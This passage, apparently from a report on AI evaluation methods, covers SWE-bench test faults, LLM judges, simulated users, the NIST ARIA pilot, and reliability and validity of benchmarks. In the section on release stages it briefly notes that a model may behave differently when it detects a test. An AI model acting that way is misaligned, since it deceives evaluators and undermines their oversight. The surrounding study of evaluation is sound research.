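The narrow tests for one problem required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution with a different name would fail. The wide tests for another problem covered three faults that the original programmer had fixed at once, but the description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

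OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failure, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500, even if every other problem was sound. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so faulty tests could have accounted for most of the remaining failures.

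They could also reward memorization rather than problem-solving. The problems and their solutions are public, and all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them from memory. A model that remembers the original solution can supply a name the description leaves out, which a model solving the problem from scratch can't do. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too.

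The tests can also pass code that a project's maintainers would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it.) The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They rejected some for poor style, some for breaking other code, and some for not fixing the fault.

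The reviewers were inconsistent too. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had really accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR used this figure as the standard for the AI-written changes:

adjusted score = (share accepted from the AI) / (share accepted from people)

If reviewers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. After this adjustment, the reviewers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test-based score on average, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no model could revise its work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

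METR found that the tests rejected valid changes in only one of 27 problems. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR's sample was small and came from three projects, while OpenAI deliberately looked where faults were likely. Both results are compatible with a benchmark that mostly rejects bad code, sometimes rejects good code, and often accepts code that needs more work. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every ranking should come with a record of such audits, of the hidden requirements in its tests, and of checks for leaked solutions, along with a second score on any cleaner set of problems.

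### What automated judges can replace

Automated judges can give verdicts on a scale that would be hard for people to match. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* drew on 170,890 LLM verdicts, which would take one person about 2,850 hours at one minute each. Ma and colleagues say LLM judges also let developers compare many variants of a system under controlled conditions and improve it quickly. A developer can rerun the same judge a month later, provided the company that supplies the model hasn't changed or withdrawn it. By then, the original doctors may be busy or may have become stricter.

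Automated judges are also improving quickly at finding definite mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well language models detect errors in research papers that evaluate public policies. The best models' recall, the share of errors they found, rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months, and the lowest cost of finding half the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year. The 99% comes from the part of the benchmark with single errors. Recall also ignores false alarms, so a judge that called every sentence wrong would have perfect recall. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott therefore assess the validity of the models' findings separately.

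The results of 99% on this task and 60% on *TASTE* are consistent because the tasks differ. A calculation error is an error regardless of who reads it, and a person can check it once a judge has pointed it out. Deciding which of two research proposals is more promising depends on a forecast and on priorities that experts only partly share. Automated judges are therefore easiest to trust when someone can verify their verdicts, and hardest to trust when the only standard is people's opinions.

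More automated verdicts reduce random error but not a judge's systematic bias. Suppose the LLM judge in evaluation B is too lenient. It accepted 450 of the 500 replies, and it would probably accept about 90% of 50,000 replies as well. The developer can correct for the leniency by asking doctors to check 50 of the accepted replies, chosen at random, and all 50 of the rejected ones. If the doctors approve 40 of the accepted replies and 10 of the rejected ones, the estimated share that doctors would approve is

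(450 × 40/50 + 10) / 500 = (360 + 10) / 500 = 74%

By the doctors' standard, the chatbot rated 90% accurate has an estimated accuracy of 74%. Because the doctors checked only 50 of the 450 accepted replies, the true figure could plausibly be about ten points higher or lower. The developer now has an estimate with a known margin of error instead of one with an unknown bias, and the doctors graded only 100 replies instead of 500.

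How much of this checking is necessary depends on the claim. An unchecked judge may be good enough to show that today's version gives fewer acceptable replies than yesterday's, because its leniency affects both versions about equally, unless the new version writes in a style the judge rates more highly. A public claim that doctors would approve the replies requires ratings from doctors. Yang and colleagues recommend checking the judge against people separately for each criterion, and relying mainly on human experts where the criterion is sensitive or the judge agrees poorly with people. A claim that patients understand the advice or act on it still requires a study with patients.

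### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays the patient's part. The developer gives it a case, such as a 58-year-old with chest pain, together with a personality and rules about what to reveal. It sends a first message, the health chatbot replies, and the two continue until the simulated patient makes a decision or reaches a limit. Somebody or something then has to judge the result, and that choice is separate:

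| | People judge | Software judges |
|---|---|---|
| **Real users take part** | Users rate their own conversations | A script checks users' decisions against the correct ones |
| **Simulated users take part** | Doctors grade conversations with simulated patients | An LLM judge grades conversations with simulated patients |
| **Nobody takes part** | Doctors grade replies to written questions (C) | A script or an LLM judge grades replies to written questions (A and B) |

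Validating the judge does not show that the simulated user behaves like a real one. Ten doctors could grade 1,000 simulated conversations correctly even if no real patient would have had those conversations.

Simulated users, unlike a fixed list of questions, can respond to what the chatbot asks. They can also repeat a case hundreds of times with one detail changed, and nobody is hurt if the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

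The main weakness of simulated users is that they tend to be better informed, more patient and more articulate than the people they imitate. A real patient, for example, may give up after two questions. A developer can instruct a simulated patient to be forgetful, but then has to guess what people forget and how often. Ma and colleagues also warn that language models may not adequately simulate varied personalities or capture differences within and between social groups.

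Two of the studies with real users also tested simulated ones. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, language models took the participants' place and talked to the same chatbots about the same scenarios. The simulated users did better than the real participants, and their results did not predict where real people would fail. Chang and colleagues had more success with *ChatBench* after training a simulated user on their participants' conversations. On new questions, this raised the correlation between the accuracy of simulated and real users by more than 20 points out of 100. However, the training required conversations from hundreds of real users, and these were about exam questions rather than the users' own symptoms.

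For now, simulated users are better at finding faults than at measuring success. If the chatbot tells a simulated patient with a heart attack to rest, the developer has found a real fault, provided a real person could have sent the same messages. But if 95% of simulated patients decide correctly, the developer still doesn't know what share of real patients would. To estimate that share, the developer would have to give some of the same cases to real people and compare the two groups. The comparison should cover their final decisions, which symptoms they mention without being asked, how soon they end the conversation, and whether both groups do better with the same version of the chatbot.

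## When: stage of release and length of use

In published schemes, "when" can mean how long people use a product or what stage of release it has reached, and it sometimes means the age of the test. For example, people use the health chatbot for an hour in evaluation D, which is a length of use, while evaluation E covers the six months after the chatbot's release, which is a stage of release.

### Three meanings of "when"

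Ma and colleagues ask how long an evaluation lasts. Engineers and regulators more often ask whether the test took place during development, shortly before release, or after the public had started using the product. Bordes and colleagues use "when" to mean an evaluation's own release date. They record it because standards change, and a method that seemed rigorous in 2018 may look inadequate by 2024.

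Four more invented evaluations of the health chatbot show that length, stage and date vary independently:

| Evaluation | Length of use | Stage | Date of the test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night, a script asks the live chatbot about chest pain and checks that it recommends an ambulance | One second, with no user | After release | 2026 |
| The live app asks people to rate the conversation they have just finished | Minutes | After release | 2026 |
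| The developer gives an unreleased version an old medical exam | Seconds per question, with no user | Before release | 2015 |
| Volunteers use an unreleased version for a month and fill in an established loneliness questionnaire | A month | Before release | 1996 |

The length of a study can also differ from the length of use. Evaluation E collects records for six months, but a patient may have used the chatbot once, for three minutes. Google's trial of chatbots that help people prepare for medical appointments ran from November 2025 to May 2026, but it was not a study of six months of use. A claim about lasting effects depends on how long each person used the system and how long the researchers followed them afterwards.

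The age of the test material matters because correct answers can change. If the answer key to a 2015 medical exam lists a treatment that doctors have since abandoned, a chatbot will lose marks for giving current advice. Bordes and colleagues list outdated categories among the limitations of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark from 2009. Replacing old questions solves this problem but makes scores from different years hard to compare. If a chatbot scored 85% last year and its new version scores 90% on this year's questions, the new questions may be easier. The developer can check by giving them to last year's version too. The date of the test material also doesn't show when a chatbot was tested, so a report should give the test date and the chatbot's version.

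### Seconds, hours and months

Ma and colleagues distinguish three time scales:

| Time scale | Length | What it can detect in the health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Milliseconds and seconds | How fast a reply appears, what a user clicks, whether an answer matches the key |
| Short-term | Minutes and hours | Whether people understand the advice and make a good decision in one sitting |
| Long-term | Days, months or years | Whether people keep using the chatbot, stop checking its advice or see their doctor less often |

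They base these on a 1985 paper in which Allen Newell and Stuart Card set out time scales of human action. Within a second or so, people react before rational thought comes into play. Over minutes and hours, they think and act within a limited situation, such as a single task. Over days and months, habits and relationships with other people start to matter. A month of use may therefore involve processes that don't occur in an hour, so researchers cannot estimate its effects by scaling up the result of an hour-long study.

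The immediate category is less uniform than the other two because it covers both users' quick reactions and automated benchmarks, which have no users. A benchmark can take two days to run and still count as immediate, since it measures performance at a fixed point in time. For benchmarks, reporting that nobody used the system is clearer than giving a time scale.

Long-term studies can show how people's understanding of a system changes. Ma and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues that found trust in AI systems changed as people used them more. For example, people may start checking the health chatbot's advice after catching a mistake, or stop checking it after twenty good answers, but an hour is usually too short for either change to happen.

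Researchers rarely study how people use a system in everyday life. Only two of the 39 papers that Ma and colleagues reviewed describe such a study. In one, participants used ContextCam for three days. In the other, members of the public used a dialogue system for more than six months. Both count as long-term, although a system may still be a novelty to its users after three days.

### Novelty effects and drop-out

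A novelty effect is a change in people's behaviour that occurs because a system is new to them. Curiosity may lead them to use a chatbot more than they will later, or unfamiliarity may make them slower with it. In either case, a short study gives a poor estimate of normal use.

*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which different groups used different versions. Messages, conversations and days of use all declined over time in every group. One version offered extra nutritional advice and prompted people each week to use it. Its users were active on significantly more days than the others. A study that ended after the first week would have overestimated later use of every version. The decline is consistent with a novelty effect, but people may also have learned what they wanted to know or grown tired of the study.

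Novelty distorts a comparison less if both groups receive something equally new. If one group gets a health chatbot and the other uses a familiar search engine, part of the difference in results may be due to novelty. Researchers can let people get used to the chatbot before measuring, or report results week by week so readers can see whether the difference lasts.

Longer studies lose participants, and the people who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose 100 people start a study of the health chatbot, and 60 like it and 40 don't. Nobody changes their mind, but 6 of the satisfied users and 30 of the dissatisfied ones leave. Of the 64 who remain, 54 like the chatbot, so satisfaction seems to have risen from 60% to 84%. In a randomized trial, drop-out can also undo the benefit of random assignment if different kinds of people leave each group. Researchers should report drop-out for each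 group and keep surveying people who have stopped using the system.

*Living with AI Companions*, the survey of Character.AI users, shows how large these losses can be. It had 1,182 participants at the start and 439 (37%) at the follow-up, an average of a year later. Those 439 included 108 people who had stopped using Character.AI. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described companionship as part of their use rose from 173 to 217. This rise cannot show that companionship grew among everyone who had once tried Character.AI, because it covers only people who continued, and those who had used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to continue.

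### Do some harms require repeated use?

The main argument for long evaluations is that some harms develop too gradually for a short test to detect. Suppose an anxious woman asks the health chatbot about a minor symptom every evening. Each reply is accurate and kind, and would pass a safety check. After three months, she can no longer dismiss a headache without asking the chatbot first. A test that examines one reply at a time cannot detect this harm, because it is a change in her behaviour that built up over many conversations. The same reasoning applies to unhealthy attachment and to overreliance, which means depending on a system more than its quality justifies.

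The argument is sound when the harm is by definition a lasting change in a person, but some signs of such a harm can appear in less than months. An hour-long study could detect a user relying too much on a chatbot, for example by accepting a wrong dose without checking it. Losing the habit of checking takes longer. Some chatbots may also start to behave badly only after several exchanges, but a tester can reach that point in one long conversation with a simulated user.

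*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots' responses to emotional dependence, tests conversations in which the dependence is extreme, so researchers don't have to wait for it to develop in real users. The user describes isolation from other people, becomes almost totally dependent on the chatbot and treats it as one of the most important relationships in their life. The researchers chose extreme cases because encouraging such dependence would be wrong whether or not AI companions are good for people in general. The test can quickly identify a chatbot that reinforces dependence, but it cannot show how many real users become dependent or whether a less encouraging chatbot would have prevented it.

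The argument also depends on small effects accumulating. They may instead fade as people lose interest, as they did in the nutrition trial, or people may learn to discount what a chatbot tells them. Only studies that follow people over time can show which happens.

### What studies of repeated use have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a large randomized study of repeated use. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied the mode of communication (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and the topic of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything the person liked). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use of it.

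Neither the kind of chatbot nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. However, Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have turned to the chatbot more. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use. There was also no comparison group without a chatbot. A trial that gave people different daily limits would better test whether heavy use causes harm.

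The year-long Character.AI survey found a similar but very small association. According to *Living with AI Companions*, people who were more engaged with chatbots at the start tended to stay more engaged, and continued engagement went with lower well-being. Through this indirect link, each additional standard deviation of initial engagement went with an estimated 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower well-being. Initial engagement had no significant direct link with later well-being.

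The follow-up survey measured engagement, time with other people and well-being all at once, so it is unclear which changed first. Monthly surveys could have shown the order.

In Kirk and colleagues' four-week experiment, people with relationship-seeking chatbots felt sadder when conversations ended. This result and the studies above suggest that feelings about a chatbot may change sooner than the rest of a person's life. They give little support to the claim that a month of ordinary use makes most people lonelier, but they don't show whether years of use might, or whether a small group suffers serious harm that isn't visible in an average.

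### Before and after release

A developer can test a chatbot before release under controlled conditions and fix problems before they hurt anyone. The disadvantage is that testers have to guess how people will use it, and they see too few conversations to find rare failures. Suppose the health chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000. The chance that a test of 1,000 conversations includes at least one such failure is

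1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095

or less than 10%. If the public then has 100,000 conversations with the chatbot, about ten will include dangerous advice.

Those ten failures help the developer only if somebody notices them. A user who follows bad advice may never report it, and the developer rarely learns what happened after the conversation. Monitoring after release therefore needs a procedure as well as data. For example, doctors could read 200 randomly chosen conversations a week, along with every conversation that mentions chest pain. The developer could use the random sample to estimate how often the chatbot fails overall, and the chest-pain conversations would be more likely to contain the most dangerous failures. The developer should also decide in advance which findings would lead it to change or withdraw the chatbot. Ma and colleagues recommend monitoring for failures after deployment and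 removing the system in extreme cases.

Real use also provides evidence that is hard to get before release. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and the effects on society that Weidinger and colleagues place in their outermost layer appear only once many people use a product. But ordinary monitoring has no control group. If emergency department visits fall after the health chatbot's release, a mild flu season could be the reason. A developer can get a fairer comparison by releasing the chatbot to randomly chosen users or regions first, which combines a trial with a release.

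Between these stages, a field test lets people use a system in realistic conditions before or outside a full release. Some field tests are much more realistic than others.

### The ARIA pilot

ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) is a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that runs three kinds of test on the same applications. In NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms what an application can do, red teaming stress-tests it with people who try to make it fail, and field testing examines how people engage with it in regular use.

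Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The three tasks were planning travel, planning meals, and giving information about a television series without revealing the plot. Red teamers tried to obtain false travel information, unsuitable recipes or spoilers. Field testers used the applications for their apparent purpose and then filled in a questionnaire. Annotators, who had not taken part in the conversations, also judged them.

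NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. The scores run up to 10, and a higher score means more risk that the application is not valid and reliable. In the pilot, an application was not valid and reliable if its output did not meet the requirements of its intended use.

| Kind of test | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | **6.30** |
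| Red teaming | **2.88** | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | **4.29** | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application's overall score is its worst (highest) score on the three kinds of test, and that score came from a different kind of test for each application. The travel planner would have scored 0.72 instead of 2.88 with model testing alone, and the meal planner would have scored 3.39 instead of 6.30 without model testing. This is evidence that one kind of test cannot replace the others.

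The exact scores deserve less weight. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from eight fixed prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs, one of which asked for them "the more raw, the better". The TV guide's field-testing score combines annotators' judgments with the testers' answers to five questions. Based on the testers' answers, its risk score was 0 for revealing spoilers but 5 for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. It may have avoided spoilers partly by telling people too little. Ordinary users are well placed to notice that problem.

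However, the result also depends on how NIST combined the answers. The published figures match a calculation that uses the median of the five scores. If NIST had used the average, the TV guide's field-testing score would have been about 3.46, and red teaming would have given the worst result instead. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because they performed different tasks. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain that the scoring method does not yet have good ways to account for uncertainty, so it is better suited to describing systems than to ranking them.

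ARIA's field testing was also less like everyday use than its name suggests. NIST defines field testing as regular use in "pseudo-real world conditions". In the pilot, the instructions began "Suppose you want to", and each session paired one tester with one application in NIST's test environment. Testers reported on a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked whether they did. By Ma and colleagues' time scales, the evaluation was short-term, so it could not detect overreliance that takes months to develop. It also did not monitor a product after release.

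NIST wants field testing to show what content people encounter, and how often and for whom the effects are good or bad. The pilot's conversations provide evidence about the content, but NIST would have to follow people afterward and compare different groups of users to learn about the effects.

### When the product changes

An evaluation result applies to the version the researchers tested. If the developer later updates the model, the standing instructions or the filters, the result is still true of the old version, but the developer needs a reason to think it also holds for the new one.

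A system can be updated during a test. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes tests of the chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport and lists platform upgrades during the pilot among the challenges. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 500 prompts before an upgrade and 500 after it, and gets 20 failures before and 5 after. The combined failure rate is 2.5%, which matches neither the old version's 4% nor the new version's 1%. Testers can calculate a separate rate for each version if they record the version with every result.

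How much of an evaluation to repeat after an update depends on the claim and on what changed. The developer of the health chatbot can run A and B on both versions overnight. A sharp fall in either score would be a good reason to delay the update. Similar scores are weaker evidence that D's result still holds, since users may respond differently to replies that score the same. After a small change, such as a new button colour, the developer could reasonably keep relying on D. If the chatbot has a new model or asks questions differently, the developer should repeat D, perhaps with fewer people.

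A product may change several times during a long study. Researchers can keep one version fixed throughout, but then the result may describe a chatbot that nobody uses any more, and it would be wrong to withhold an important safety fix. If they allow updates, they measure the effect of a changing service, which is closer to what people experience, but they cannot easily attribute that effect to one version. To estimate the effect of an update, they could give it to a random half of the participants first.

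An update can also affect people directly. *CoMPASS* cites a study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues that documented grief in an online community for people with AI partners when one version of a model replaced another. Testing each version separately with new users would not detect this grief. A developer would have to survey existing users before and after the change.

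## Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether repeating a measurement gives consistent results, and validity is whether the evidence supports the claim somebody draws from it. Suppose the developer of the health chatbot surveys users before and after an update, and their average trust score falls from 4.1 to 3.8 out of 5. The questionnaire may give slightly different results every time, which would be a problem of reliability. Even if the fall is real, it could mean that people dislike the new layout, not that they trust the advice less, which would be a problem of validity.

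### Reliability beyond agreement between raters

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between judges, but a measurement can be inconsistent in other ways. Ma and colleagues name three aspects of reliability: stability over time, equivalence of different versions, and internal consistency.

Researchers check stability by repeating the measurement and comparing the results. The developer could ask the same 100 users the trust questions on two Mondays. If the gap is too short, people may remember their earlier answers, and if it is too long, their trust may actually have changed.

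A chatbot's total score can stay the same across repeated tests even when its individual answers change. Suppose the chatbot takes the 1,000-question exam of evaluation A twice and gets 900 right both times, but 50 answers change from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. The stable score is enough for comparing chatbots, but it is less reassuring for a patient who asks one question once, because the chatbot may answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

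Equivalence matters when an evaluation has more than one version. The developer might split the exam into two sets of 500 questions and keep one set secret. The sets are equivalent if chatbots get about the same scores on both. The letter and prose versions in the asthma experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues were far from equivalent, because GPT-5.2 answered mostly incorrectly when it had to give a letter and always correctly when it answered in prose.

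Internal consistency is whether the parts of an evaluation measure the same thing. The usual statistic for a questionnaire is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* questions,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total scores)

Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. If people who give one question a high rating also give the others high ratings, their totals spread widely, the fraction is small and alpha is close to 1. If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. Here are five users' answers to three questions about trust:

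| User | "I trust its advice" | "I would follow its advice" | "I would rely on it again" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Variance** | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 14.0 |

α = 3/2 × (1 − 5.2/14) ≈ 0.94

Now replace the third question with "The text is easy to read", and suppose the users answer 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3. The variance of that question is still 2.0, but the variance of the totals falls to 8.0 and alpha to about 0.53, because readability has little to do with the other two answers. (A real study would need far more than five people.)

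Alpha rises with the number of questions, so a high alpha does not prove that a questionnaire measures only one thing. If every pair of questions correlates at only 0.2, three questions give an alpha of about 0.43 and twenty give 0.83. Factor analysis is a better check because it identifies groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. A low alpha is not always a fault. For example, a safety score might combine missed emergencies with wrong doses, and a chatbot can make one error often and the other rarely.

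Factor analysis requires models' answers to individual questions, which benchmark results often leave out. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish these answers by default, and introduces an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 test items. With only a total score, an outsider cannot tell whether a model improved across the whole test or only on questions it had seen in training.

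Researchers who evaluate systems with people rarely measure any kind of reliability other than agreement between raters. Of the 39 papers that Ma and colleagues reviewed, one reported Cronbach's alpha. None repeated a measurement after an interval or compared two halves of a questionnaire.

Whole studies can be unreliable too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes three checks. A second team can rerun the same analysis on the same data (reproducibility), analyse the same data in another reasonable way (robustness), or collect new data (replicability). In research it cites from the social and behavioural sciences, 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original numbers. About half of published claims were replicated with new data. Passing one check is almost no evidence that a study will pass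 the others.

### Reliable but invalid

A scoring script can be perfectly consistent and still invalid. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an examination of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks. This can happen when the correct outcome is to leave a booking unchanged, because a script that checks only the outcome can't distinguish good judgment from inactivity. The agent would score 38% again if the test were repeated, but the score wouldn't measure skill at booking flights.

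Human judges can also agree on ratings that aren't valid, for example when they grade conversations with an unrealistic simulated patient. Caban describes research in which an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the user. More judges, or more consistent ones, would not remove that difference.

Although reliability does not guarantee validity, a measure needs some reliability to be valid. If most of the variation in a trust score is random, the score cannot closely track trust or anything else.

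### Eight kinds of validity

Researchers use "validity" with many adjectives in front of it. Each of these eight kinds leads to a different question about the chatbot's evaluations:

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | Question about the health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Whether the evaluation measures the abstract thing that the claim is about | Does the exam score in A measure the ability to give good health advice? |
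| Content | Whether the tasks cover every important part of that thing | Do the 500 questions in B include pregnancy, children's illnesses and mental health? |
| Criterion | Whether the results match or predict an accepted outcome outside the test | Do chatbots with better grades in C also give advice that fits later diagnoses in E? |
| Convergent | Whether the results agree with other measures of the same thing | Do the LLM judge in B and the doctors in C rank several chatbots in the same order? |
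| Discriminant | Whether the results differ from measures of other things | Do the doctors' grades for accuracy in C simply follow how polite the replies are? |
| Internal | Whether the thing the researchers varied caused the difference | Did the chatbot cause the better decisions in D, or did the control group have less time? |
| External | Whether the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and versions | Would D have the same result with people over 80? |
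| Ecological | Whether the conditions are like those of ordinary use | Do people who imagine chest pain in D act like people who have it? |

Construct validity is the broadest of these. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks treats content, criterion, convergent, discriminant and ecological validity as ways to assess it. The trial guidelines instead list an unrealistic study environment, which is a problem of ecological validity, as a threat to external validity. Both classifications make sense because, if people do not take an imagined illness seriously, evaluation D may fail to measure medical decisions at all, or it may measure them correctly but in a situation unlike real life.

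Gaps in content validity are easy to overlook because every question in a test can be good even when the test omits whole subjects. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple because students sit it without calculators. A model's score therefore does not predict how well it would handle larger numbers. Caban cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the capabilities of concern under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant questions, 61.6% dealt with the tendency to invent facts, and none dealt with self-replication or evading human oversight. The analysis covered only public benchmarks, so it does not rule out private testing for these capabilities by developers.

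Other lists include more kinds of validity. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, include face validity, which is whether a measure looks reasonable. They consider it subjective and recommend supplementing it with other evidence. They also include consequential validity, which concerns the effects of measuring something. For example, if the developer pays bonuses for higher trust scores, its staff may make the chatbot sound more certain than it should.

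### From an idea to a number

Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from political science that separates four levels of measurement. The background concept is the range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which states what the researchers will observe. The measurement instrument is the procedure for observing it, such as a questionnaire, a set of instructions for raters or a scoring rule, and the measurements are the results.

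Take the claim that people trust the health chatbot:

1. **Background concept.** Trusting a chatbot can mean believing that it is accurate, acting on its advice, feeling comfortable with it, or expecting the company to keep conversations private. Patients, doctors and privacy lawyers may each have a different meaning in mind.
2. **Systematised concept.** The developer defines trust as acting on the chatbot's medical advice without checking it elsewhere. This leaves out comfort and privacy.
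3. **Measurement instrument.** In evaluation D, software records whether participants consult another source before they decide. A script counts the people who followed the advice without doing so.
4. **Measurements.** Of 200 participants, 170 followed the advice unchecked, so the trust score is 85%.

A measurement can go wrong in its instrument or in its definition. If the software cannot detect that people looked up a symptom on their own phones, the instrument is faulty, and better software would fix it. If patients object that trust also includes privacy, the definition is too narrow for the claim, and improving the software would not help.

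A different definition of trust can also reverse the conclusion drawn from the same data. Suppose the chatbot gave good advice to 160 of the 200 people and bad advice to 40, and that 136 of the 160 and 34 of the 40 followed it without checking. That is 85% of each group, so trust is high by the developer's definition. If the developer had instead defined trust as how much more often people follow good advice than bad, the score would be 85 − 85 = 0 percentage points, because people could not tell the two apart. A safety team would probably prefer the second definition.

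Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often skip the second level and go straight from a word to a test. This keeps people without technical training from taking part in deciding what the word means. Patients can discuss what trust should mean, but few could work out from a scoring script which meaning was chosen. In the paper's main example, measuring text that demeans social groups, a linguist listing offensive language patterns could easily omit calling disabled people "inspirational", and people from those groups might point out the omission.

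A four-level analysis is more worthwhile for some concepts than for others. Developers gain little from it when they measure how many seconds a reply takes to appear, but much more when they measure trust, empathy or harm, since reasonable people disagree about what those words cover. An obvious objection is that the analysis is a lot of work for evaluations that more or less function already. Wallach and colleagues reply, fairly, that researchers who have thought about their assumptions will find it easy to write them down.

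### How benchmark makers support their claims

The review by Bean and colleagues shows how often benchmark makers take these steps. To find benchmarks of language models, the researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly published between 2018 and 2024. GPT-4o mini screened the 2,189 matches, and 29 experts read the 522 that remained and kept 445. The experts then answered the same questions about each benchmark's concept, tasks, scoring and claims.

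Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure. Among those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one, so only about 41% of the papers (0.782 × 0.522) had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence or argument for construct validity. In 12.3% of cases, test items were chosen solely because they were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0%, some of the items were chosen this way. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

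The review covers conference papers, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies produce and use. The experts' judgments were also only moderately consistent. For 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52 after correcting for chance.

A benchmark without a published justification may still measure what its name suggests. Branford and Kraft (2026) therefore go further than the figures support when they cite the review in *The Benchmark Trap* and conclude that the lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they object when people treat it as a measure of general logical reasoning. They also note that models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because GSM8K's questions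 have leaked into training data.

### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure what their makers intended, which counting justifications cannot show. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how closely each pair of rankings matched.

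If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order (convergence), and the rankings from a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark should agree less (discrimination). The main analysis used 48 benchmarks, after the researchers dropped four on which the best models barely outscored the middling ones and four on which the answer format distorted the rankings.

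Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed with each other, but they agreed about as well with capability benchmarks under other labels, apart from those for summarisation. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly, and for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

Desai and colleagues found that, among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped formats only by whether an LLM judge did the scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted similarity. If two LLM-judged tests of the health chatbot agree, the developer should therefore check whether they share a quality criterion or only a kind of judge.

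The widely used benchmark BBQ appears to be mislabeled as a test of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release new models.

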